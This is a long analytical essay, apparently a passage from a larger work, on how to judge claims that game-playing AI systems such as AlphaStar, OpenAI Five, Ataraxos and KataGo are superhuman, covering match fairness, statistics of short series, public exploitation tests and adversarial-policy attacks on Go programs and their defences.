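The final version, after 44 days of training, played 30 ladder games with each race. DeepMind rated it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server, and at Grandmaster level with every race. The paper also gives TLO's rating, 6,334, which allows a comparison with one of the players AlphaStar had beaten in December. By the ladder's model, which resembles Elo's, the chance that player A beats player B is approximately

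P(A beats B) ≈ Φ((rating of A − rating of B) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins out of 30 | Rating | TLO's expected chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 54% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 69% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 81% |

TLO, who had lost 5–0 in December, would have been the favourite against all three. The Protoss gap is too small to mean much after 30 games, but the result is far from the easy win the earlier score suggests. The new interface isn't the only reason for the difference, because TLO had been playing an unfamiliar race in December and AlphaStar now had to handle more maps and more kinds of opponent.

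Vinyals and colleagues made a more modest claim in *Nature* than the January blog post had. They claimed Grandmaster level, not superiority to the best professionals, and their evidence supports this. The claim concerns average-case performance. Opponents had agreed to take part but did not know when they were facing AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not directly measure how exploitable the program was under repeated play. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of the test because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's after 50 games.

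AlphaStar's interface still differed from a human player's. It read lists instead of a picture, and these included details that people must remember or infer, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, how soon it could attack again, and units hidden behind others. Outside its camera view, AlphaStar knew the type and exact position of visible enemy units, could select any set of its own units, and could target locations more accurately than a human. Within the view, it aimed less accurately than people do because it chose targets from a coarse grid.

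TLO, who advised on the limits, found the new version's control precise but not superhuman, and thought it played fairly. His opinion is useful because he had played against the December version. But he was also on the team and coauthored the paper, so this was not an independent check.

### How much the limits mattered

In the same paper, Vinyals and colleagues measured the effects of the camera and the speed limit separately. To test the camera, they compared programs that had only learned to imitate human games. The program with the whole-map view beat the strongest standard built-in opponent in 96% of games, while the one with the camera won 87% and so failed to win about three times as often.

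Speed had a more surprising effect. The team trained versions under different action limits and rated them against a fixed set of other programs:

| Action limit, compared with the one chosen | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| None | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, and doubling it made the program worse. (On this rating scale, unlike the chess one, a lead of 129 points means winning about 58% of the time.) The paper suggests that the faster versions may have spent their training perfecting battle control and learned fewer strategies.

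This experiment is good evidence that AlphaStar's method did not depend on extreme speed, but weaker evidence about the December matches. The versions it tested had learned to play under their limits, whereas the December versions had learned to win with fast bursts and might have done badly without them. The experiment also used only one map and one race, with shorter training. Its opponents were programs, which don't tire or lose track of a battle as people do, so speed may help more against humans.

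### Two views of a fair match

One view is that a program should have the same limits as its opponent, as exactly as possible. Korzekwa gives the main reason: computers are already known to be faster than people and better at keeping track of many things at once, so the interesting question is whether they make better decisions. In its strictest form, this means a program that gets only the pixels on the screen and has human reactions and speed. (AI Impacts' 2016 survey of experts had also asked about a program that sees only video of the screen.)

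This standard is appealing but hard to apply. The dispute over APM showed that it is not obvious how fast a person is, even with a recording of every command. People also differ in speed, and the same person is faster at some tasks than others. A program could match the whole human range of action rates and still have an advantage because every click was perfect.

The other view is that speed limits only need to be tight enough that a player must have a good strategy to win. Vinyals and colleagues argue that StarCraft's designers built the game around human limits, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game because inhuman speed makes some strategies useless. On this view, a few remaining differences between the AI and human players are acceptable if they do not upset the game's balance, but someone has to judge whether they do. DeepMind consulted professional players and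 staff from Blizzard, the game's maker, and acknowledged that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in such matches.

A practical compromise would be to cap a program's combat speed at the lowest speed at which a professional has won, which was 215 APM in Korzekwa's sample. If a program won under that cap, faster actions could not explain the win, although its accuracy might still be inhuman. A loss would reveal less, because most professionals could still act faster than the program.

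How much a match should limit a program's speed and vision depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is only that the program wins, its speed is part of its ability, as it was for the chatbots that were more persuasive than experts until researchers slowed them down. In January 2019, DeepMind claimed that AlphaStar won through better decisions. Testing that claim required a match in which AlphaStar had no large advantage in speed or vision, and it had such an advantage in its ten wins.

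### Grok 5 and T1

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match with much stricter limits on what the machine could see. He wanted Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, to play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. Sheep Esports reported that, under Musk's conditions, Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with no better than 20/20 vision, and could not react or click faster than a human. T1, the reigning world champions, accepted, and a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's developer, offered to discuss the proposal. In December, T1's star player, Faker, said he expected to win (Mukherjee, 2025, *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk's Grok 5 AI*).

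The match does not appear to have taken place. Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026), and Musk had suggested in November that it might need another two or three months. T1 are also no longer the obvious opponents, since they lost 3–1 to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming in the semi-final of the 2026 world championship (유, *T1은 BLG에 졌지만 '페이커'는 작년의 자신에게 지지 않았다*, 2026).

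No more detailed rules seem to have been published. The camera condition is stricter than any AlphaStar faced, because Grok would have to recognize everything in the picture for itself. The speed condition has the same gap as DeepMind's original figures, because "no faster than human" could refer to an average or to a peak during a fight, and it sets no limit on accuracy. Musk's two conditions also don't specify whether a single model could control all five characters, which would remove the need for teammates to communicate.

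Musk also claimed that Grok 5 would be able to play any game "just by reading the instructions and experimenting", according to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*. But by late 2025, xAI had a team working on getting Grok to League of Legends' highest rank, according to Outlook Respawn's *Musk Pulled Engineers Off Projects to Fix Grok's Gaming Knowledge*. If Grok won after special training for the game, that would be good evidence that it was better than T1 at League of Legends, but not that it could learn an unfamiliar game from the instructions.

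## Short series against unprepared opponents

OpenAI Five won two games against OG, and AlphaStar won five each against TLO and MaNa. Even under fair rules, these scores would not show how often the machine would win in a longer series, or whether it would keep winning once people had studied it. Simple statistics can quantify the uncertainty from so few games. The effect of study is harder to measure, but OpenAI twice let the public play its Dota systems, and the results provide some evidence.

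### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of winning each game, and the games are independent. It then wins *n* games in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. The usual lower bound on *p* is the value at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Wins without a loss | 95% lower bound on the true win rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
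| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

By this standard, it takes at least five straight wins to rule out an even contest, and a 2–0 win cannot rule out that OG would have beaten OpenAI Five in almost four games out of five. That is very unlikely, but the evidence against it comes mostly from things other than the score. OpenAI Five had won its previous ten listed games against professionals, and it won one of the OG games in 21 minutes.

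### Adding series together

Combining AlphaStar's 5–0 wins over TLO and MaNa into a 10–0 record raises the lower bound from 55% to 74%, but only for its average win rate over those ten games. The higher bound doesn't apply to its win rate against either player, because the games against one don't measure its chances against the other. Suppose AlphaStar was certain to beat TLO, who was playing an unfamiliar race, and had a 55% chance in each game against MaNa. It would still have won all ten games about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

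Changing the system between games causes the same problem. DeepMind used different versions of AlphaStar against the two men, and a bound on the average performance of several versions might not hold for a particular version.

The formula also fails if a developer chooses which series to announce after seeing the results. A system that wins exactly half its games has a 25% chance of winning a two-game series 2–0. If it plays five such series in private, its chance of winning at least one 2–0 is 76%. Judging a private match therefore requires knowing how many others were played. This criticism does not apply to AlphaStar, because DeepMind reported both of its December series.

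### The one-on-one Dota bot

Professional players study recordings of each other's games before they meet. In most exhibitions against a machine, they have few recordings or none, so they have to learn how it plays during the match. MaNa won his sixth game against AlphaStar after losing five, although he was facing a different version by then. OG had more information about its opponent, because OpenAI Five had already played in public. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OG tried to exploit the system's weaknesses and still lost.

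An earlier OpenAI system shows how much results can change when people have time to play against a machine. The system was a bot for one-on-one Dota 2, in which each player controls a single hero and wins by killing the other's hero twice or destroying a tower. On 11 August 2017, it beat Danil Ishutin (Dendi), a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at The International. The same day, OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a bot that "beats the world's top professionals" under standard tournament rules and had been undefeated against many of them that week.

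Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gave a fuller record:

| Date | Opponent | Bot's result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy, a top all-round player | 10–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL, the top one-on-one player | 6–0 |
| 10 August | SumaiL, against the previous day's version | 1–2 |
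| 11 August | Dendi | 2–0 |

The version that beat Arteezy ten times in a row lost two games out of three to SumaiL a day later. Three games is a small sample, but the result shows why the 74% bound from the first series applied only to Arteezy. Arteezy had said that SumaiL could work out how to beat the bot, though SumaiL called the newer version unbeatable.

Excluding the games with the older version, the bot's record that week was 26–1, which gives a lower bound of about 84% on its win rate. But that record combines several versions, because OpenAI kept changing the bot. Pajkatt had won by buying an unusual item early, a magic wand that restores health, so OpenAI added that purchase to the bot's training. Later versions had more training and a new routine for the opening seconds. The version that played Dendi won 60% of its games against the version from the day before. OpenAI was learning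 from each match, while each new opponent faced a bot that nobody outside the company had practised against.

OpenAI also set up the bot at an event at The International, where players could try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of winning strategy. One was to repeatedly lure the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player's hero around the map, until dozens were following and the bot's undefended tower fell. Another was to buy two cheap items that made the player's hero faster than the bot's, which gave an early kill and left the player needing only one more. The third, which required real skill, was to hit the bot with three to five attacks in quick succession at the very start. Several players managed this with ratings between 6,000 and 7,000, well below Arteezy's 10,000.

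OpenAI did not report how many of the 1,000 games the players won, so the bot may still have won the great majority. But players much weaker than Arteezy now had ways to beat the bot that he had not found in ten games. OpenAI's claim that the bot could beat top professionals was well supported for professionals who had never played it, and OpenAI did not extend the claim to people who knew the bot's weaknesses. OpenAI said the bot could be confused in situations very different from those it had seen.

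### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, just after the OG match, OpenAI ran a much larger test by letting anyone play OpenAI Five online, still under the 17-hero rules. OpenAI said that month that it had known clever strategies could exploit its one-on-one bot, but that it did not know how far this was true of the five-hero system. Berner and colleagues explain that beating the world champions once "does not prove a broad understanding" of the challenges human players can present.

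In OpenAI's Arena, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 (99.4%). WIN.gg reported that its learning was switched off, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. The Arena was therefore a much better test than the 2017 matches, in which OpenAI could fix a weakness before the next opponent played.

In 3,140 of the 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game. People often quit when they were losing, sometimes straight after an unfavourable draft, so OpenAI counted these games as wins. That is reasonable for most of them, though Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a few probably ended for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins out of 4,117, or 99.0%. (GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combined the smaller number of wins with the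 higher percentage.)

The 42 losses came against only 29 teams, fewer than one in a hundred, and one of those teams won ten times. GamesBeat reported that these 29 teams won 24% of their games, which implies that they played about 175 in total. That percentage exaggerates how good they were, because it includes teams that got lucky once and leaves out equally good teams that did not. But luck cannot explain the team with ten wins. If every team had the average 0.6% chance of winning each game, even a team that played 100 games would have had less than one chance in a billion of winning ten.

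It took 459 games for anyone to win, and only three teams had won after 1,000 games. People may have won more often later because they were sharing what they learned, but with so few wins the increase could easily be chance.

The winners were also strong players. GamesBeat put their average rating at 6,500, while OpenAI's 2017 figures put the median Dota player below 3,000. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the Dota community had catalogued every weakness it could find, but that nobody had discovered an exploit that was easy to carry out. The numbers support this, and OpenAI Five was far harder to exploit than the one-on-one bot. Brockman also said the result gave more confidence that future AI systems could be made robust in the wild. Four days of play in one game are limited evidence for so broad a claim, especially since one team found a way to win ten times.

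### Why 890 Elo points do not help

Rearranged to give the lead for a win rate *E*, the Elo formula becomes

*d* = 400 · log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)).

OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 890 points, more than twice the lead that makes a player a 10-to-1 favourite. Excluding abandoned games, the lead is about 800 points. Against the 29 teams that beat it at least once, its win rate was 76%, which corresponds to a lead of only 200 points.

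None of these numbers applies to a team that knows a reliable trick. Suppose that such teams played 0.5% of the games and always won, and that OpenAI Five won 99.9% of the others. Its overall win rate would be

0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 99.4%,

the same as in the Arena, so its Elo lead would also be about 890 points. The Elo formula would give each of those teams a 0.6% chance in a game that they were certain to win. If the trick spread until half of all teams knew it, the system's win rate would fall to about 50% and its lead would vanish, although the system itself had not changed at all.

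### Ataraxos and the Stratego champion

A recent match gave the human side a better chance to learn. Stratego is a two-player board wargame in which each player sees where the other's pieces are but not what they are. Players find out by attacking, so bluffing is a large part of the game. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) claimed a "vastly superhuman level" for a system that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The work appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe's report for MIT, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

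The system, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the team's public archive of the series, records 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss for Ataraxos. If each draw counts as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points.

It makes sense to treat the 20 games as one sample because there was a single opponent and the system's strategy was fixed. The 95% lower bound is 54% for Ataraxos's chance of winning a game and 78% for its chance of at least drawing. This is good evidence that it was better than Niemeijer, and according to the archive, such a margin is unprecedented at the top level of human play. The result is much stronger evidence than a 2–0 or 5–0 score, even though Ataraxos did not win every game.

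Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could probe for weaknesses in one game and exploit them in the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the machine. In a match between two people, both would have adapted. Playing a fixed program 20 times gives a person a real opportunity to study it, which partly answers the complaint about unprepared opponents. Still, 20 games is little time to find a flaw that might take a community weeks. AtaraxosAI's account of the series mentions no practice period beforehand and no separate test of exploitability.

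Exploitability matters more in Stratego than in most board games because the pieces are hidden. A player who always bluffs in the same situation becomes predictable, so a good strategy must randomize its choices. In theory, a player with a perfect mixed strategy could publish it in full and still not lose on average. Exploitability is how far a real system falls short of this. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, optimal play between equal sides averages 0. Niemeijer averaged (1 − 15) / 20 = −0.7, so he did not exploit Ataraxos on average. But exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, and one champion's poor score doesn't limit how well another opponent might do.

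Some press coverage claimed much more. Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) wrongly reported that AI had beaten a human at Stratego for the first time and that humans had won every earlier match. Google DeepMind (2022) had already reported that its program DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, which required beating people. Ataraxos's achievement was to beat the best of the human players by a wide margin.

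### A better series

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a longer test in a less famous game. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two players expand across a grid, mostly hidden from each other, and try to capture the opponent's base. Each can make only one move every half second, so a program cannot win by acting faster. The team put one fixed version of its program on the public ladder for two months. It played 1,147 rated games, won 82.5% of them and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. The site records every game, and the team released the replays.

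They also reported results for separate groups of opponents, each with its own lower bound:

| Opponents | Program's record | Win rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rated below 80 | 306–40 | 88.4% | 85% |
| Humans rated 100 or more | 110–48 | 69.6% | 63% |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 73.8% | 68% |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64.0% | 51% |
| Human.exe, a rule-based program | 13–0 | 100% | 79% |

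Mithraaaa and shimatetsu are the two highest-rated humans, and their rows include a few games from after the two months. The overall 82.5% depends on who was online, and is too high for the strongest players and too low for the weakest. After 50 games, the shimatetsu result only just rules out an even contest. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, had 256 games in which to find a weakness and still lost almost three-quarters of them. No professional had nearly that much practice against AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

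Straka and colleagues were careful with their evidence in other ways. They describe the ten weekly standings as one continuous record rather than ten independent tests. When they recalculated the ratings by several methods, their program always came first, but the estimated chance that some other player was at least as good ranged from under 1% to 25%. To support calling the program superhuman, they combine the standings, the ratings, the results against each group of opponents and the two head-to-head records. The long record against Mithraaaa is the most convincing evidence because it does not depend on the rating method.

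The ladder gave players no strong reason to look for flaws in the system. Most people on a ladder want to raise their own rating, so they prepare for ordinary opponents. A developer who wants to claim that people cannot beat a system should let them practise against the exact version used in the match, publish its past games, and offer a prize for finding a way of playing that makes it lose repeatedly. The prize should require several wins in a row. With a 0.6% chance per game, as in the Arena, at least one of thousands of teams will probably win once by luck, but a given team would win three particular games in a row only about once in five million attempts.

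The organizers should also publish results by date, because a system whose win rate falls from month to month probably has a weakness that people are learning to exploit. If the developer fixes the weakness, the new version needs a new series. An unclaimed prize is reassuring only to the extent that people tried to win it, so the report should also include how many people tried and how many hours they spent.

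## Deliberate search for weaknesses: attacks on Go programs

A prize for beating a system relies on people to find its flaws by hand. Researchers can also train a program to look for them, as one team did with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

### Exploitability and its lower bound

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a formal definition of exploitability for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In slightly simpler notation,

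exploitability(*σ*) = max over *τ* of *u*(*τ*, *σ*) − *v*,

where *σ* is the fixed strategy, *τ* is any strategy the opponent might choose, *u*(*τ*, *σ*) is the opponent's average result, and *v* is what the opponent would average if both sides played perfectly. Exploitability is never negative, and a perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, *v* is 0. Someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each does worst against an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the exploitability is 0.25. In Go, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *v* is 0.5 if each side plays Black in half the games, so exploitability is at most 0.5.

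In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can do this. Researchers instead train one attacker, *τ*′, and measure how well it does. Since the best response does at least as well as any particular attacker,

*u*(*τ*′, *σ*) − *v* ≤ exploitability(*σ*).

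An attack's result is therefore a lower bound on how exploitable a system is. A failed attack proves very little, because a better attacker might have succeeded. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems of many interacting agents, tightens this bound by training three attackers with different methods and reporting the result of the most successful one.

An attacker's low winnings are hard to interpret. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), attackers trained against a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker won less as the program improved, ending at about 0.25 units a round. The program may have had fewer weaknesses by then, or it may have become too difficult for a small attacking network to learn to beat.

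A high win rate against KataGo isn't necessarily surprising. No program plays Go perfectly, so anyone with enough computing power could train a better player that beats it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues say they would hesitate to call this an attack. They wanted an adversarial policy, a strategy trained to beat one particular system rather than to play Go well. Such a policy should take little computing power to train and should lose to players whom KataGo beats.

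### Training the attacker

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches by playing out promising moves and replies and evaluating the positions they lead to. Each step of this search is called a visit, and more visits make the program stronger. Without search, the version that Wang's team attacked plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

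KataGo learned by playing against itself. The attacker played only against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The team also changed how the attacker searched. A program trained by self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the attacker used the output of KataGo's network. The team could run that network on any position, although the attacker never used its internal weights. This method predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo does not search, but underestimates its strength when it does. A more accurate version simulated KataGo's whole search at every turn, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits, so the main attack used the simpler version.

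The attacker started as a random network, which would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. KataGo's entire training history is public, so the team first trained the attacker against an early, weak version and switched to a later one whenever the attacker won often enough. After reaching the latest version, they let KataGo search, first with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. The attacker's network could learn even from lost games, because it was also trained to predict details such as which side would end up owning each point on the board.

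### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, each trying to control more of the board than the other. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas KataGo controlled. KataGo passed while far ahead by human standards, and the attacker then passed too and won on points.

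The attack worked because of how computers usually score Go. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The Tromp–Taylor rules that computers use skip this step, so a few doomed stones can stop a player from scoring the whole area around them.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was trained on these rules and configured to use them, with its optional human-style features switched off. This is a good reply to the objection that KataGo did nothing wrong, but claims of superhuman play at Go normally refer to the game people play. Under human scoring, the trick would have gained nothing. The attack also worked badly once KataGo searched. When KataGo used just 8 visits, the attacker won 15% of games with its usual search, though it won 88% with a version that used more compute. It lost all 1,000 games against a KataGo modified with a hand-written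 rule against passing too early.

### Capturing a ring

The team then repeated the training against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The new attacker found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the whole group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is normally safe, or "alive", because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

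*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post explaining the research, describes the attack step by step. The attacker makes a small, barely alive group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from the outside and starts to fill its liberties. KataGo could still save the ring with moves that a weak human player would find, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture. It then loses so many stones that it cannot recover.

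The attacker used 600 visits per move and had the following results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

If the two sides played Black equally often, the 97.3% means KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.473, close to the maximum of 0.5. The last row is less precise, because 50 games give a 95% range of about 58% to 83%. But in those games KataGo searched almost 17,000 times as much as its opponent, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search clearly helps KataGo, but nobody could use enough to make it safe.

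Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. That is much less than building a better Go program would take, but it is still substantial, and more than the pass attack required.

### A beginner beats the attacker

Tony Wang, a Go novice, played two games against the ring attacker and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The team's page *Human games* notes that the attacker was at a disadvantage because it chose its moves as if Wang would reply like KataGo. The team doubts that a better model of Wang would have changed the result, because the attacker also does poorly against some earlier versions of KataGo.

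Since KataGo beats professionals, these results form a cycle, and an Elo rating for the attacker based only on its games with KataGo would be absurdly high. A 97.3% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points. The team estimated that KataGo was already more than 500 points above the best human at 512 visits, and it is stronger at 4,096. The attacker would therefore be rated over 1,100 points above the world's best player.

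Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that in games like Go, such cycles become rarer as players get stronger. KataGo's actual training did not converge to an unexploitable strategy, although idealized versions of self-play provably do, which is a theoretical reason to hope that self-play prevents the problem.

### People learn the method

The attack matters more to claims about human players because a human can also carry it out. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customized KataGo and the strongest program available on the online server KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. In the other game, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

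By the 95% standard used for short series, 14 wins out of 15 give a lower bound of about 72% on his chance of winning a game. He also beat the program after giving it nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a top human player would almost certainly beat anyone. Separately, he beat KataGo itself running at 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine, a strong amateur, needed skill as well as knowledge of the trick to beat KataGo this way. According to the forum post, readers probably couldn't do the same, because his level is comparable to that of an international master in chess, well below the top professionals but far above most club players. The attacking program itself, however, could be beaten by a beginner.

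Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without any retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are stronger than any human. The team pointed out in a comment on the forum post that an ordinary player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be in the world's top 250. The attacker plays worse than a competent amateur. Pelrine did much better against Leela Zero than the attacker, winning six of nine games at 4,096 visits and another game at 100,000 visits.

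Other people have since used ring attacks against several programs, including FineArt, a strong Chinese program. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists six programs with the weakness. Keeping a program's network private would not protect it, because someone can learn the attack on a public program and use it elsewhere. At about the same time, another research group trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games at 800 visits.

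### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on the forum post. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group shaped like a branching tree, but in a ring the total can keep going round. The network then counts the same liberties two or three times and rates the group as much safer than it is.

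Wu tested part of this by editing positions that KataGo had misjudged. When he broke the ring, KataGo stopped misjudging the position, even if the group inside was still surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring itself is the problem, but not that double-counting is the mechanism. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

He also attributed the error to a lack of examples. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so counting them wrongly barely affects a network's results. A network can therefore perform excellently on average while still making the error, and further self-play does little to correct it.

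### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the known weakness, and all three failed against new attackers. The weakness had seemed fixable because people can explain it to a novice in a few minutes, and because an attacker in Go can only make legal moves and so has far less freedom than someone typing text to a chatbot.

KataGo's developers had already started using one of these defences. From December 2022, they started a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions containing rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But Wang's team then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

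Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later versions, which had received more than twice as much of the defensive training. Adapting the old attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92% and used only 8% of the computing power spent on the defence. The adapted attacker still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

These attackers won less often when KataGo searched more. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives win rates of 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 against the strongest network from December 2023. A new attacker later won 56% at 65,536 visits against a stronger network from May 2024. The attackers were different and each win rate is only a lower bound on the network's exploitability, so the higher figure doesn't show that KataGo became more exploitable in those five months.

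The researchers also found a new weakness, the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. More search fixes this more easily than it fixes the ring problem. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, called it a blind spot only two or three moves deep, and guessed that the network had failed to learn a rule that almost never matters.

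In another defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo to resist an attacker, then training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers. But the last attacker beat the last version in 90% of games, after training with 26% as much computing power as the defence. It still won 42% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Every attacker captured a ring, and a human would barely notice the differences in the rings' size, position or the stones inside them.

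The last defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. If convolution caused the problem, this might avoid it. The team trained a transformer to professional level, but it also lost to the original ring attack. This result counts against Wu's double-counting explanation, or at least against the idea that it explains every case, and fits better with his point about missing examples.

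These defences stopped every attack used in their training, and Wang's team found that attackers needed more computing power for each percentage point of wins against a defended KataGo. The team thought it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would eventually take too much computing power to be practical. But the old attacker's win rate was 0%, so testing a defence only against it would have wrongly suggested that KataGo was secure.

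### KataGo in 2026

In an interview that Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still described the underlying research problem as "still unsolved". Too many details can vary, including the number of liberties, the size of the enclosed spaces and how many groups are fighting at once, so some combination will always be missing from the training examples. (The conversation may be a year or two older than the article, because the host speaks of the original research as fairly recent.)

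KataGo has become stronger since then. KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and the developers released transformer-based networks later that year. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports fewer errors in complicated fights but doesn't mention any test against ring attacks.

Nobody seems to have published an attack trained against the 2026 networks. The rise in KataGo's ratings does not show how well these networks would resist one, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which rarely create rings. The 2024 transformer is a reason to doubt that a new architecture alone would solve the problem, though the new networks may do better if their training also included many ring positions. The safest assumption is that the known attacks now work less often but that a new attack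 trained against these networks would probably still succeed.

### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

Go programs might be unusually fragile, as Wang's team acknowledged. But a result from a card game suggests that other game-playing programs are fragile too, and that two programs of similar strength can differ greatly in how exploitable they are.

Legends of Code and Magic is a two-player card game designed for AI competitions, in which players cannot see each other's hands. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses its moves without search. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) repeated an earlier attack on ByteRL by training an attacker against a frozen version of it. The attacker eventually won 90.1% of games.

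Rubin also built an agent that samples possible hidden cards and searches through plans for its turn. One version scored 50.5% against ByteRL, so the two were practically equal. An attacker trained against a similar version won 61.9% of games, 28 percentage points less than an attacker trained the same way against ByteRL. A direct match between the two programs would not have shown this difference.

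The comparison is not exact because the agent sampled different numbers of possible hands in the two tests and knew its opponent's deck only when facing the attacker. Search may also have made it harder for this type of attacker to learn to beat the agent, in which case a better attacker could win more often. More sampling did not make the agent safer, as the attacker won 69.3% of the time when the agent sampled 64 possible hands per decision instead of 16.

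### Is KataGo superhuman?

According to the forum post's title, there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. A common reply is that KataGo is superhuman against anyone not using this attack.

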